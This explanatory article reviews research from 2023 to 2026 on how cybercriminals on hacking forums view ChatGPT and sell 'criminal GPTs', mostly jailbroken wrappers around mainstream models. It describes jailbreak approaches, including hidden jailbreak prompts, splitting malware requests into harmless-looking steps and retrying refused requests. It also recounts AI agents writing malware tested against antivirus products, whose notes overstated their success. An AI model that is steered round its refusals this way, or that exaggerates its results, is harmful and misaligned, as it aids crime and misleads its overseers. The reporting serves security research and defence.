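# The Sophos X-Ops study of cybercriminals' distrust of ChatGPT and criminal GPTs, November 2023

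## What Sophos X-Ops examined, and how

In November 2023 the British security company Sophos published *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of what users of four criminal forums were writing about ChatGPT and similar tools. Many users doubted that ChatGPT was much use for crime, and some accused the sellers of chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT, of running scams. The study describes the forums only as they were in 2023, and Sophos' account has since changed. Its *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) describes attackers as "moving beyond experimentation".

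The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code in response to requests. OpenAI trains it to refuse some requests, including those for malicious software (malware). A jailbreak is a request worded to make the model answer anyway. During 2023, sellers also began to offer criminal GPTs, chat tools advertised for crime, which Sophos calls "GPT derivatives". A criminal GPT may run on its own model, or it may be a wrapper, a thin program that passes the user's requests to someone else's model, often with a hidden instruction added.

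A criminal forum is an online message board where users discuss and trade hacking tools, stolen data and access to other people's networks. Users write under nicknames, and buyers use a seller's thread to ask awkward questions and complain. On some forums, a user who feels cheated can open an arbitration thread, where the accused seller answers or pays the money back and the moderators decide. Sophos described this process in a January 2025 follow-up study, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. These threads leave a written record of what users think of a product, and outsiders with an account can read much of it.

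Sophos X-Ops read the posts for the study. Sophos (2022) announced the unit in July 2022 as a link between three existing teams: SophosLabs, Sophos SecOps, which handles security operations, and Sophos AI. Christopher Budd wrote in *Sophos X-Ops FAQ* that the unit had more than 500 specialists and that the company builds their intelligence into all its products rather than selling it separately. Sophos earns its money by defending customers against the people whose posts it was reading. A company in that position usually has more to gain from alarm than from calm, so the study's calm findings, which the unit called "counter to our expectations", are slightly more credible.

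### The alarm over WormGPT and FraudGPT

Sophos X-Ops undertook the study in response to that summer's news. In July 2023 Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with the email-security company SlashNext, described WormGPT in a post that also ran as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023). Kelley had gained access to the tool and asked it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, a type of fraud called business email compromise. Kelley called the results "unsettling", and the word appeared in headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminal AI tool WormGPT produces ‘unsettling’ results*, although the evidence shown was one persuasive email.

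Later the same month, the security company Netenrich announced FraudGPT, which a seller had been promoting on the messaging service Telegram since 22 July, with subscriptions from $200 a month. Netenrich based its description of what FraudGPT could do largely on the seller's promotional material. Sophos recalls that commentators went further, with fears of "mutating malware" and talk of a "frenzy" on underground forums. Its researchers did not dispute that criminals would try to exploit LLMs, but considered it unclear what criminals in general thought of these tools, and what they were using them for beyond a few publicised incidents.

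Two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini, had already addressed much the same question in August 2023. In *Hype vs. Reality*, they asked whether generative AI was disrupting the criminal underground as it was disrupting the technology industry, and answered "No." Sophos learned of their work while writing up its own and noted that the two agreed in places. The agreement adds some support, but less than two separate bodies of evidence would, because both teams read Hackforums, XSS and Breach Forums and discuss several of the same adverts.

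### Four forums

Sophos chose two Russian-language and two English-language forums. The descriptions in this table are the company's own.

| Forum | Language | Main business | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Russian | Access to networks; also malware, leaked data and stolen logins | More skilled and professional |
| XSS | Russian | A marketplace alongside wider discussion | Similar to Exploit in their caution about practical uses of AI |
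| Breach Forums | English | Leaked databases, logins and personal data | "Lower-end" |
| Hackforums | English | Long-running general hacking forum | "Lower-end", with a reputation for script kiddies |

In forum slang, a script kiddie is an unskilled user who relies on tools written by others. Sophos does not explain how it graded skill, and it allows for exceptions. Investigators have tied some Hackforums users to high-profile malware, and one of the clumsiest novices in the study was on XSS. The broad ranking is consistent with an August 2023 article about WormGPT on Krebs on Security (2023), in which the journalist Brian Krebs described Hackforums as a "sprawling, English-language community" and Exploit as "far more serious". WormGPT first went on sale on Hackforums and later reached Exploit.

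These are large boards. XSS had been active since 2013 and had more than 50,000 registered users by July 2025, when Ukrainian authorities arrested its alleged administrator, according to CyberScoop (2025). The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of the Founder* reports that the first version of Breach Forums claimed more than 340,000 members in March 2023. A count of posts in the tens is small relative to these memberships, although the number of accounts is not the number of people and many accounts never post.

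Breach Forums also has a gap in its history that affects any count of its posts. Its founder launched it in March 2022 as a successor to RaidForums, whose domains US authorities seized. In a later timeline, Sophos dates the founder's arrest to 15 March 2023, the closure of the first version to 21 March and the launch of the second to 12 June. The study covers the second version, which held less than six months of posts when the study appeared, unless the new administrators had carried over old threads. This version did not exist for most of spring 2023, when ChatGPT was still new.

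### Reading posts, and counting some of them

Researchers went through the four forums looking for posts about LLMs, to learn what users did with them, what they thought of them, and what they thought of tools like WormGPT. They then sorted the posts by theme and reported examples, with translations from Russian where needed. The study has 57 numbered figures, nearly all of them screenshots of posts or adverts.

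The study's statements that "many" users doubted a tool and "some" defended it are based on the researchers' impressions from reading a lot of threads. The researchers interviewed nobody and ran no survey, and Sophos doesn't describe drawing a statistical sample, for instance by picking posts at random and sorting each one as favourable or hostile. Their impressions are respectable evidence, but they can't be turned into percentages.

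The researchers do not report buying or systematically testing a criminal GPT. They could judge the code that users posted publicly, and they found none of the AI-generated malware on the two English-language forums novel or sophisticated. For the tools on sale, they relied on adverts and other users' experience, such as one user's attempt to get malware out of a demo of a tool called XXXGPT. Kelley's post, by contrast, used output from the tool it discussed but offered little on whether criminals were impressed by it.

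The study's only count comes from two of the four forums, where Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI and almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The researchers took this as a sign that discussion of LLMs had not exploded, but said they would want more research before drawing firm conclusions. They suggested that many criminals may have seen generative AI as still in its infancy, whereas cryptocurrency was a mature technology with an obvious place in their work. That makes cryptocurrency a demanding comparison, since a topic could get far fewer posts and still be actively discussed. The count also measures discussion rather than adoption, meaning regular use of a tool in real crimes.

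Readers cannot repeat the count because Sophos does not name the two forums it counted or give its search terms or start and end dates. It also gives no totals for the other two forums and does not make clear whether "fewer than 100" applies to each forum or to both together. The search terms could matter a good deal because forum users do not all use the same words. One Russian-speaking user whom Sophos quoted in the 2025 follow-up wrote mostly of "neural networks", and a search for "ChatGPT" alone might have missed a post like that.

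The missing totals may matter more. By August 2023 Hackforums had a section called "Dark AI", as Sancho and Ciancaglini reported, and Sophos found stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale most often on Breach Forums. If the two counted forums were Exploit and XSS, the count left out the forums where AI was probably discussed more. The follow-up makes this plausible but does not confirm it. It gave figures for two Russian-language forums and said, without giving a number, that an English-language forum specialising in data breaches had more posts about AI.

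The follow-up is also easier to interpret on this point because it states the period and compares AI with other topics. It reports that one Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about GPTs or LLMs in a year, against more than 1,000 on cryptocurrency and over 600 threads in the section for the forum's core trade, selling access to networks. These figures, from a year later, suggest that the 2023 count was not an anomaly, at least for that kind of forum.

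Before presenting any posts, the Sophos researchers warned that the opinions in them "cannot be considered as representative of all threat actors’ attitudes and beliefs" ("threat actor" is the security industry's term for an attacker), and they called the work an exploratory assessment. They added that livelier discussions might be taking place in less visible channels. There was good reason to think so, since Sancho and Ciancaglini traced FraudGPT and three similar products to a Telegram channel named "Cashflow Cartel". A study of four message boards would capture only secondhand traces of what buyers and sellers said there.

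### What changed in the press release

Most people who heard of the study did so through a press release of 28 November, Sophos' *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023). The release also announced a second report, for which Sophos staff had used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and a shop template to build a fake online store with a login page that stole passwords, and then hundreds of similar sites within minutes. Unlike the forum study, which recorded what criminals were writing, this report demonstrated what a criminal could do. On its website, Sophos placed the release under a line about anticipating AI-based attacks and preparing detections, which the company sells.

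Sophos' release made several claims stronger than those in the forum study, most clearly about the tools. According to the release, the researchers found ten ChatGPT derivatives whose creators claimed they could be used to launch cyber-attacks and develop malware. The study lists the same ten, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, but two of its entries contradict that description. The researchers saw only brief mentions of PrivateGPT, as an LLM that works offline, and found no indication that it was meant for malicious use. HackBot was described as a tool for security researchers and penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weak points.

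So the claim can hold for eight tools at most, and some of those are doubtful. BlackHatGPT and DarkGPT are listed as promising an uncensored ChatGPT, which suggests criminal use but not specifically malware. The study describes PentesterGPT inconsistently. The opening summary groups it with tools claiming abilities like WormGPT's, but the tool's own entry describes it only as "security-themed". The label "ten criminal GPTs" is therefore loose, since at least two items on the list are something else.

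A smaller change in the release affects the study's best-known finding. In the study, many users doubted what the criminal GPTs could do and whether they were new, and some accused the developers of being scammers. In the release, "many criminals" worried that the creators were trying to scam them. The study has no count to support either "some" or "many", but the researchers chose the more cautious word when they were working from the threads.

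The release also describes jailbreaks and stolen ChatGPT accounts as the majority of posts, where the study has only "a lot" and "a significant amount". In a quotation from Budd, by then director of X-Ops research, "fewer than 100" and "almost 1,000" became 100 and 1,000, and the wish for further research was omitted. The forums were described as "dark web forums", a term usually reserved for sites that require special software, although anyone can open Hackforums in an ordinary browser.

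Reporters largely worked from the release. Infosecurity Magazine printed the round numbers and listed the ten tools with their supposed purpose. *Cybercriminals wary of AI usage in operations* (Shannon Williams, 2023) did the same the day after the announcement.

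## Why forum users doubted ChatGPT, and what they used it for

Sophos found users on all four forums who doubted that ChatGPT could help much with crime. Their practical objections were that it wrote poor code, that it refused requests, that security software might recognise its output, and that someone might be reading their queries. Better models would fix the first problem, but not necessarily the other three.

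### Poor code and refusals

An Exploit user called ChatGPT "completely useless" for completing malware code, and a Hackforums user pointed out that people could just google things. Some doubters expected ChatGPT to improve. Another Exploit user, who had noticed a clear improvement between versions 3 and 4, guessed that "version 5 or 7" would be full AI.

Of the forum users' complaints about ChatGPT, the one about code is now the most outdated. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker, discovered by the company in May 2026, who used about a dozen AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) to write malware and test it against commercial security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules. A person still reviewed the work, but Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of effort to days. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

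Refusals depend on what a company trains its model to refuse rather than on how well the model writes code. One Hackforums user failed to get past ChatGPT's restrictions and planned to write malware "with baby steps" instead, starting with a small script that looked harmless by itself. Another wrote a program that responded to a refusal by searching Google, giving ChatGPT the results and asking again, up to five times. Sophos did not test the program, but suspected most people would give up and use Google. The jailbreaks users shared were mostly no better than those already on social media.

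Forum users still discussed getting around AI refusals more often than they expressed doubt about AI in 2025. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, sorted 163 threads by theme. The threads dated from January to July 2025 and came from 21 forums, including Exploit, XSS and Breach Forums. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the themes they recorded, and scepticism about AI's value 8.8%. They had selected threads about criminal uses of AI, so these figures leave out users who ignored the subject. Refusals were evidently still a nuisance in September 2026, when a forum seller was offering an "uncensored" AI subscription as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude, according to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*.

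### Detection and surveillance

One Exploit user worried that AI-written code would be easier to detect. This may be because antivirus programs look for code that resembles known malware, and a model's code could become easy to recognise if it writes much the same code for everyone who asks. However, a Hackforums user claimed that a keystroke recorder made with AI had gone undetected on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products.

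Better models help attackers only up to a point, because the makers of security software adapt too. In the May 2026 case, the agents' notes recorded near-universal success against the products under test. Sophos' analysts, whose company made one of those products, did not think the evidence fully supported this.

Some users feared surveillance, a concern that had little to do with how good the model was. An Exploit user suspected that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, might use the code people generated to improve its antivirus software, and concluded, "I would only touch this with heavy gloves." A Breach Forums user wondered whether police could see ChatGPT queries, and who would be the first to get "nailed" because of them.

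Later events confirm the suspicion that OpenAI can read and report what users type. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that, in a case unrelated to hacking, OpenAI flagged a user's conversations and a referral to the FBI led to an arrest. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases.

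Yet the fear does not stop people from using these services. In one thread from Sophos' 2025 follow-up, a user who felt isolated by their criminal work admitted talking to GPT-4 every day for almost two years. When someone objected, the user agreed that this was "opsec suicide" (opsec, or operational security, means the precautions a criminal takes to avoid being identified). *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), an analysis by the security company Cisco Talos, provides stronger evidence. Talos researchers collected logs of requests from attackers' own machines, where the attackers had been running cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Only 3.2% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded concerned operational security, although the users who raised it assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were helping the police.

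A model on the criminal's own computer would avoid the surveillance and many of the refusals, and a Breach Forums user predicted in 2023 that people would develop small offline models for this reason. But an XSS user complained in June 2025 that such models would never offer "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones. That was an exaggeration, but these users did have to choose between the most capable models, whose owners could watch them, and weaker ones they could run privately.

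### Who experimented and who waited

On Exploit and XSS, where the more professional users gathered, people mostly discussed how they might use AI one day. One Exploit user opened a thread "to share ideas", and another asked whether it was feasible to imitate voices to deceive people. Sophos saw little sign of users on either forum trying to make malware with AI, although someone on Exploit shared a tool for guessing the passwords of remote computers.

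Users on Breach Forums and Hackforums, by contrast, posted programs they had made with AI for controlling other people's computers, recording keystrokes or stealing passwords. Almost all were in Python, a common programming language, and Sophos judged them neither novel nor sophisticated. Some users didn't know where to begin, like the Breach Forums member who asked how to use ChatGPT to hack anyone.

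Sophos suggests that skilled users thought the technology was too immature and were looking ahead, while unskilled users were trying to get something out of it as it was. That is plausible, but skilled users also have more reason to keep a working method secret. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum users may withhold their most valuable knowledge. If they do, an expert forum would show little activity even if its members were using the technology. The comparison is also between forums, and nobody measured the skill of individual users.

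The forum someone uses is only a loose guide to their skill. A novice on XSS announced a scheme, worked out with ChatGPT's help, for a website that would turn visitors' selfies into pictures with celebrities and give them malware to download. Screenshots in the post showed a folder with the user's full name, an Instagram tab with their first name and what appeared to be their face.

### Uses that worked

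Most of the successful uses were mundane. Hackforums users reported that ChatGPT helped them with routine programming, creating test data and converting code libraries from one programming language to another, though they sometimes had to fix the results by hand. A programmer can check converted code by running it, and ChatGPT is unlikely to refuse a request to convert a library. Malware that has to get past a stranger's antivirus software is harder to test, and ChatGPT is more likely to refuse to write it.

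ChatGPT was also good at languages. One user recommended it over Google Translate for writing to targets in other countries, and Sophos's 2025 follow-up describes a discussion of how well various tools translated between Russian and English. Translation is also useful for social engineering, or tricking people into handing over money or information. A fraudulent message doesn't have to be perfect, and the sender loses very little if it's bad.

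The best evidence for this last use came from outside the forums. By November 2023 Sophos had already seen AI used in romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends the victim online and then proposes a fake cryptocurrency investment. The 2025 follow-up adds that Chinese-language groups running similar frauds often used AI for text and images. Hardly anyone on the four forums admitted to using AI in a real attack.

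### XSSBot

The administrator of XSS added a chatbot called XSSBot to the forum. It replied to topics that users opened in a special section, and anyone could continue the conversation by quoting it, up to a limit of ten replies per topic. The announcement described the section as both technical and entertainment, and warned that ChatGPT was "crude" by itself. It restricted questions to the forum's own subjects, banning those about the weather, biology, economics and politics.

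XSSBot was least likely to help with hacking requests, because it was a wrapper for gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's restrictions still applied. Sophos reproduces an exchange in which the bot refused to explain how to write malware. In another, a user asked for a password-guessing tool and the bot recommended learning about ethical hacking instead. Someone tried to jailbreak it and failed.

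XSSBot did write an advert for one user's freelance services. The user then deleted the request, probably to hide where the text had come from, and tried several times without success to get the bot to delete its reply.

Forum members had welcomed the bot enthusiastically, so hostility to AI does not explain why it did poorly. The bot also sent a criminal forum's questions to an American company, which was what worried the more cautious users on Exploit and Breach Forums.

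### January 2025: spam and research on targets

Sophos X-Ops published its second look at the forums on 28 January 2025, and in a press release that day Sophos (2025) called the shift since 2023 slight but noteworthy. Forum users still did not discuss AI much. One Russian-language forum had several times as many posts about cryptocurrency as about AI. Another forum's AI section, open since 2019, held fewer than 300 threads, while its section for selling network access had gained more than 1,700 in the past year. Sophos acknowledged that this could count as fast growth for a subject that had been widely known for only two years.

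A handful of users had now begun to use AI. One advert offered a spamming service that used ChatGPT, and an apparent developer was giving away a mass-mailing program that could generate each email as it went out. Another user used AI to help research people or companies from public sources, but still double-checked everything and called the AI "just an assistant that helps save time". Like the uses that worked in 2023, these jobs are repetitive and tolerate mistakes.

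Sophos found no sign of anyone using AI to develop new malware or new ways to exploit software flaws. One user advertised "the world’s first AI-powered autonomous C2", a system for directing infected computers, then admitted it was a product of their imagination. Posting AI output had also become embarrassing. A prominent user told another to "stop copy pasting ChatGPT to the forum", and in arbitration threads users accused sellers of using ChatGPT to write their code, or even their defence.

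Exploit, where people had mostly been sharing ideas in 2023, was changing too. In March 2025, in a thread that Dupont and colleagues reproduce, its members asked for an AI section and the forum's staff created one. One member wrote that AI was "already an integral part of our work".

### June 2026: a prominent topic, with doubts

The third assessment, *AI in the underground*, came from a different Sophos team, the Counter Threat Unit. It calls AI a "prominent topic" in criminal communities, a description that would not have fit Sophos' findings in 2023 or 2025. Infosecurity Magazine covered the findings on 18 June 2026 in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026).

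Sellers were now offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model. Since January, the researchers had also seen more offers to hire AI specialists or partner with them. One recruiter who had previously looked for blockchain developers and call-centre staff wanted a prompt engineer, someone skilled at wording requests to a model. These offers are better evidence of demand than enthusiastic posts, because people seldom advertise for help with a tool they consider useless.

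The size of the change is harder to judge, because the Counter Threat Unit gives no post counts to compare with the earlier ones. It also read Telegram channels as well as forums, which may explain some of the difference. But another security company, BI.ZONE, saw the same trend. *Dark AI* (2026), its report, says that AI attacks had come up only in isolated posts before 2025, and that at least seven forums had threads devoted to them by the time it was published.

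Fewer criminals regularly used generative AI than talked about it. In June, Sophos wrote that only a limited number had built it into their tools for deceiving people, and that it had not verified sellers' claims about their products. The July report, *AI Security 2026*, says that AI-assisted social engineering has "moved from experimental to operational". Its summary supports this with much the same material as in June, adverts for voice bots and fake romantic profiles, although the body of the report adds incident data from other companies. An advert shows that someone is trying to sell a voice bot, and positive reviews suggest that some people bought one, but neither shows how many people use it.

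In 2023 users complained that AI could not do the work. Such doubts persisted in 2026, but some users now feared that AI would replace them, especially in writing malware and scripts. One user quoted by Palmer expected AI to take money from people who wrote malware by hand and to make the products worse. The worry dated back to at least April 2025, when a malware author on another forum, Dread, argued that AI still produced "trash/unsafe code" and then admitted, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here" (quoted by Dupont and colleagues). Some of the contempt for AI on these forums may therefore come from self-interest and be a poor guide to what the models could do.

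On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find software flaws and combine them about as well as highly skilled people. It chose not to release the model publicly for that reason. Established forum members discussed the news at length. Some still reacted with disbelief, and there were claims that company executives were "overreacting", while many others speculated about what they could do with such a model. The sceptics had only the announcement to judge because the public had no access to Mythos, whereas the Exploit user who called ChatGPT useless in 2023 could have tried it.

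## What buyers of criminal GPTs paid for and received

A criminal who paid for a GPT in 2023 might receive nothing, a wrapper around a public model, or a model that answered without refusing. Forum users argued over which of these each seller was offering. Sophos only recorded their arguments, but Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington bought such tools and tested them for *Malla* (2024). "Malla" is their name for a malicious LLM application.

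### From advert to payment

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums, including Hackforums, XSS and Breach Forums, between November 2022 and October 2023. They collected 13,353 listings, of which only 25 advertised criminal GPTs. Eleven sellers posted those 25 listings, which covered 14 products. The first, CodeGPT, appeared on Hackforums in April 2023, and most of the others followed in July and August, when WormGPT was in the news.

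A typical advert listed the tool's price and abilities and included screenshots of it carrying out a malicious request. Buyers paid, often in cryptocurrency through a storefront website, and waited for a login or a program. Only three of the 14 products came with a free sample, so buyers of the other 11 had to pay before they could try them.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT's developer announced it on Hackforums in March 2023 and released it in June. Sancho and Ciancaglini record prices of €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation. The developer assured buyers that WormGPT was a customised system and not a jailbreak of ChatGPT, which he called unreliable. In August he told Krebs on Security that WormGPT had used GPT-J 6B, a small, freely available model, since its launch, and that roughly 200 customers had paid.

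By then he was removing features from WormGPT, which he said now blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. He also said he wanted people to see it as an uncensored AI rather than a criminal one. Yet in late July he had told a forum user that he was "99% sure" its malware would get past most antivirus products.

WormGPT's developer closed the project on 8 August, blaming the press attention. In his farewell post, which Sophos reproduces, he described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and added that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. This remark compares results and does not settle which model WormGPT used. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hackforums, but the claim that it was based on GPT-J rests on the developer's word. If the claim is true, his admission makes sense, because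 GPT-J was much weaker than ChatGPT.

Some users were sorry that WormGPT had shut down. One complained that their licence had stopped working, and others on Hackforums and XSS said it had been a scam. Sophos reported these accusations but did not prove them. Kelley had used the tool in July, so the product worked then. Losing access after a few weeks is a real grievance, but it differs from never receiving a product.

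Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. Almost all of it came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging about $990. Another 57 payments, in Ethereum, averaged about $27, well below the price of a month's access. This is odd because the researchers say they checked the amounts against the sellers' prices. The last payment arrived on 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed, and the storefront was still online in June 2024.

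The Telegram channel Cashflow Cartel offered FraudGPT for $90 a month, alongside DarkBARD at $100, DarkBERT at $110 and a lifetime subscription to DarkGPT at $200. Its administrator claimed more than 3,000 successful users but said he was only a reseller. Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional material and demo videos, but no concrete proof that any of the four worked. The offers disappeared from the channel before the end of August. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that anyone could have developed four separate models so quickly and suspected that the products were wrappers running on stolen accounts. Forum users also accused FraudGPT's sellers of fraud, without proof.

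### XXXGPT and Evil-GPT

XXXGPT was advertised on XSS in July 2023 for $90 a month. The seller claimed to have a team of five experts and posted a set of posters, one of which misspelled Google's chatbot Bard as "BART". An XSS user asked what the seller was offering and whether it was just a jailbreak prompt. Lin and colleagues obtained a copy and found that it was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak, running on Poe, a public website where anyone can set up a chatbot.

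Evil-GPT, which appeared on Breach Forums in August, cost $10 and came with a single screenshot. Users liked it. One wrote that it was no good for complex malware but might be worth the money to someone who wanted to "play around". According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, a user who had tried it said it needed an OpenAI API key. Another user pointed out that it could still be a bargain if the seller supplied an anonymous key and working jailbreaks. Buyers seem to have judged these tools largely by their price and what the sellers promised, and to have expected little for $10.

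### What the researchers' money bought

Lin and colleagues always asked for a free sample first. They obtained nine of the 14 products, two of them free. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to deal with them. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing, although the products' websites promised to email access automatically.

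Three of the ten products the researchers paid for never arrived. This supports the forum accusations, which had lacked evidence. The support is weaker for WormGPT because the researchers gathered their samples between April and October 2023, so they may have paid a storefront that was still taking money after the project had closed. A seller might also have withheld a product after suspecting that the buyer was a researcher, but this is less likely where delivery was supposed to be automatic.

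The nine products they did obtain varied widely. The last column of the table gives the share of requests for malicious code that produced code that compiled, meaning a computer could at least turn it into a runnable program.

| Product | Price | What lay behind it | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | About two thirds |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | About two thirds |
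| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | More than half |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | About half |
| CodeGPT | 10 Hackforums tokens | A jailbreak prompt | Under a third |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | About a fifth |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | About a fifth |
| MakerGPT | 10 Hackforums tokens | A jailbreak prompt | About a tenth |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | About one in twenty |

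The researchers identified some of the models by reading the products' source code and others by monitoring the websites' network traffic. EscapeGPT's traffic, for example, contained the names of both GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak called "gpt-evil". For EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT, they also trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models to determine which model each product's answers most resembled. The classifier was 87% accurate in testing, and its results for these three products matched the other evidence.

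Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 were older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed the user's request to them without a jailbreak. A wrapper could therefore still give buyers the model without refusals that the advert promised. FreedomGPT also used a model that did not refuse, but anyone could download that model for free.

When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which relied on them, stopped working. EscapeGPT's website also shut down, so the four products that were best at writing code had all gone by March. Four of the weaker ones survived: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. Yet 24 of the 25 original listings were still up, so a newcomer would have seen nearly the same adverts as before but could have bought only the poorer tools.

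### How well the products worked

The better products wrote malicious programs that antivirus software missed. Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine products the same 31 requests, three times each. VirusTotal flagged none of EscapeGPT's compiled programs and only one of DarkGPT's. Two security professionals then checked 30 programs that had compiled and evaded VirusTotal, half from the paid products and half from free chatbots. They judged 26 to be malicious, with functions such as stealing browser cookies or deleting files. WolfGPT did best at phishing emails. About two thirds of its emails were readable and got past a spam filter, partly because they were short.

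These results disprove the forum users' broadest suspicion, that all criminal GPTs were scams or useless, but they don't show that the tools were powerful. The researchers took the requests from the sellers' own adverts, which presumably featured tasks the tools could handle. A short, new program can also pass VirusTotal simply because it doesn't resemble known malware, and still be caught by its behaviour on a victim's computer.

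In a harder test, the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. Of the programs produced, 22 compiled, but none worked when run against a real installation. More than a third of these only printed a description of the flaw. Seven out of a larger set of 39 succeeded against WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable training program. The tools could therefore produce generic attacks, but not ones fitted to a particular target.

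Phishing produced with criminal GPTs was also easier to spot than older phishing. Eighty-three people judged a mix of genuine and fraudulent messages and websites. They recognised 78% of the emails from criminal GPTs as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and the gap was wider for websites. Because the test hid senders' addresses and web addresses, the results reflect the quality of the writing and design more than how many people would fall for a real attack.

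A higher price did not mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at everything. Lin and colleagues also tested 198 free malicious chatbots on the public sites Poe and FlowGPT, and these chatbots were on average better at writing code than BadGPT or XXXGPT. The comparison slightly favors the free chatbots, because the researchers had kept only those that gave at least one usable answer. Still, the results support the advice of a Hackforums user, quoted by Sophos, who warned others not to pay for "basic gpt jailbreaks".

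### From trained models to jailbreak services

Trend Micro, which now publishes this research under the name TrendAI, examined the market again in May 2024. *Back to the Hype* reports that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models. Training a new model cost far too much when jailbreaking an existing one still worked. Sellers were offering what the researchers call "jailbreak-as-a-service", an anonymous connection to a model such as ChatGPT and a jailbreak that the seller kept up to date.

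Some sellers, including EscapeGPT's, said openly that they were offering jailbroken access to an existing model. BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as a new criminal model, but the researchers followed a web address visible in its demo video and found a page that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI. The product therefore existed in some form, although Lin and colleagues had paid for a product of that name and received nothing.

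Trend Micro put products with bold claims and no demonstration in a separate category of potential scams. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) lists FraudGPT, XXXGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT among them. Lin and colleagues had obtained samples under the last four names, and three were among the better ones. Several sellers may have used the name DarkGPT, but the mismatch shows how easily someone judging from adverts can mistake a crude product for a fake one.

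The Trend Micro researchers told SecurityWeek that criminals paid for these services because they feared being traced if they used ChatGPT directly, the same worry Exploit users had voiced in 2023. A jailbreak service hides the buyer's account from the AI company, but the company still receives the requests, and the buyer must also trust the seller.

Xanthorox, which sellers began advertising on criminal forums in February 2025, cost $300 a month. Its developer claimed to run custom models on private servers. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a hands-on test by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of Trend Micro, found that the tool wrote effective, well-commented malicious code. But it could not access the internet, had no information on fairly recent software flaws, and responded in a flirtatious persona that the researchers found annoying.

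Xanthorox's hidden instructions also contained a jailbreak, which would be unnecessary for a model trained to obey. When asked, Xanthorox identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. Sancho and colleagues thought this might explain why Xanthorox had no internet access, since Google could have noticed and blocked suspicious browsing.

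Other products of the time had similar origins. CyberScoop reported that the security company Cato Networks had traced two tools on hacking forums to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and to a model from the French company Mistral. The difference matters to a buyer because xAI could cut off a tool that uses its service, while criminals can run Mistral's Mixtral model themselves, as a Cato researcher explains in The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*.

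### The market in 2026

In July 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published *Cybercrime in the age of AI*. The report divides most criminal AI into jailbroken wrappers, resold access to mainstream models, and products that do not exist, and it calls custom-trained criminal models "vanishingly rare". ThreatDown examined the websites of four products, including Xanthorox and a new WormGPT. The sites' code and network records pointed to ordinary suppliers, including Google Cloud, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

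The most detailed case is Kriminal, which promises an AI with no filters. Access started at $12.99 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes the service as Grok in disguise. The evidence came from the site's code and, separately, from the chatbot's answers about itself, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026).

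A wrapper is about as capable as the model behind it, and the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-3.5. Calling a criminal GPT a wrapper therefore no longer implies that it is worthless, as it did in 2023. Kriminal's customers may be misled about what they are buying and still get a more useful tool than WormGPT was.

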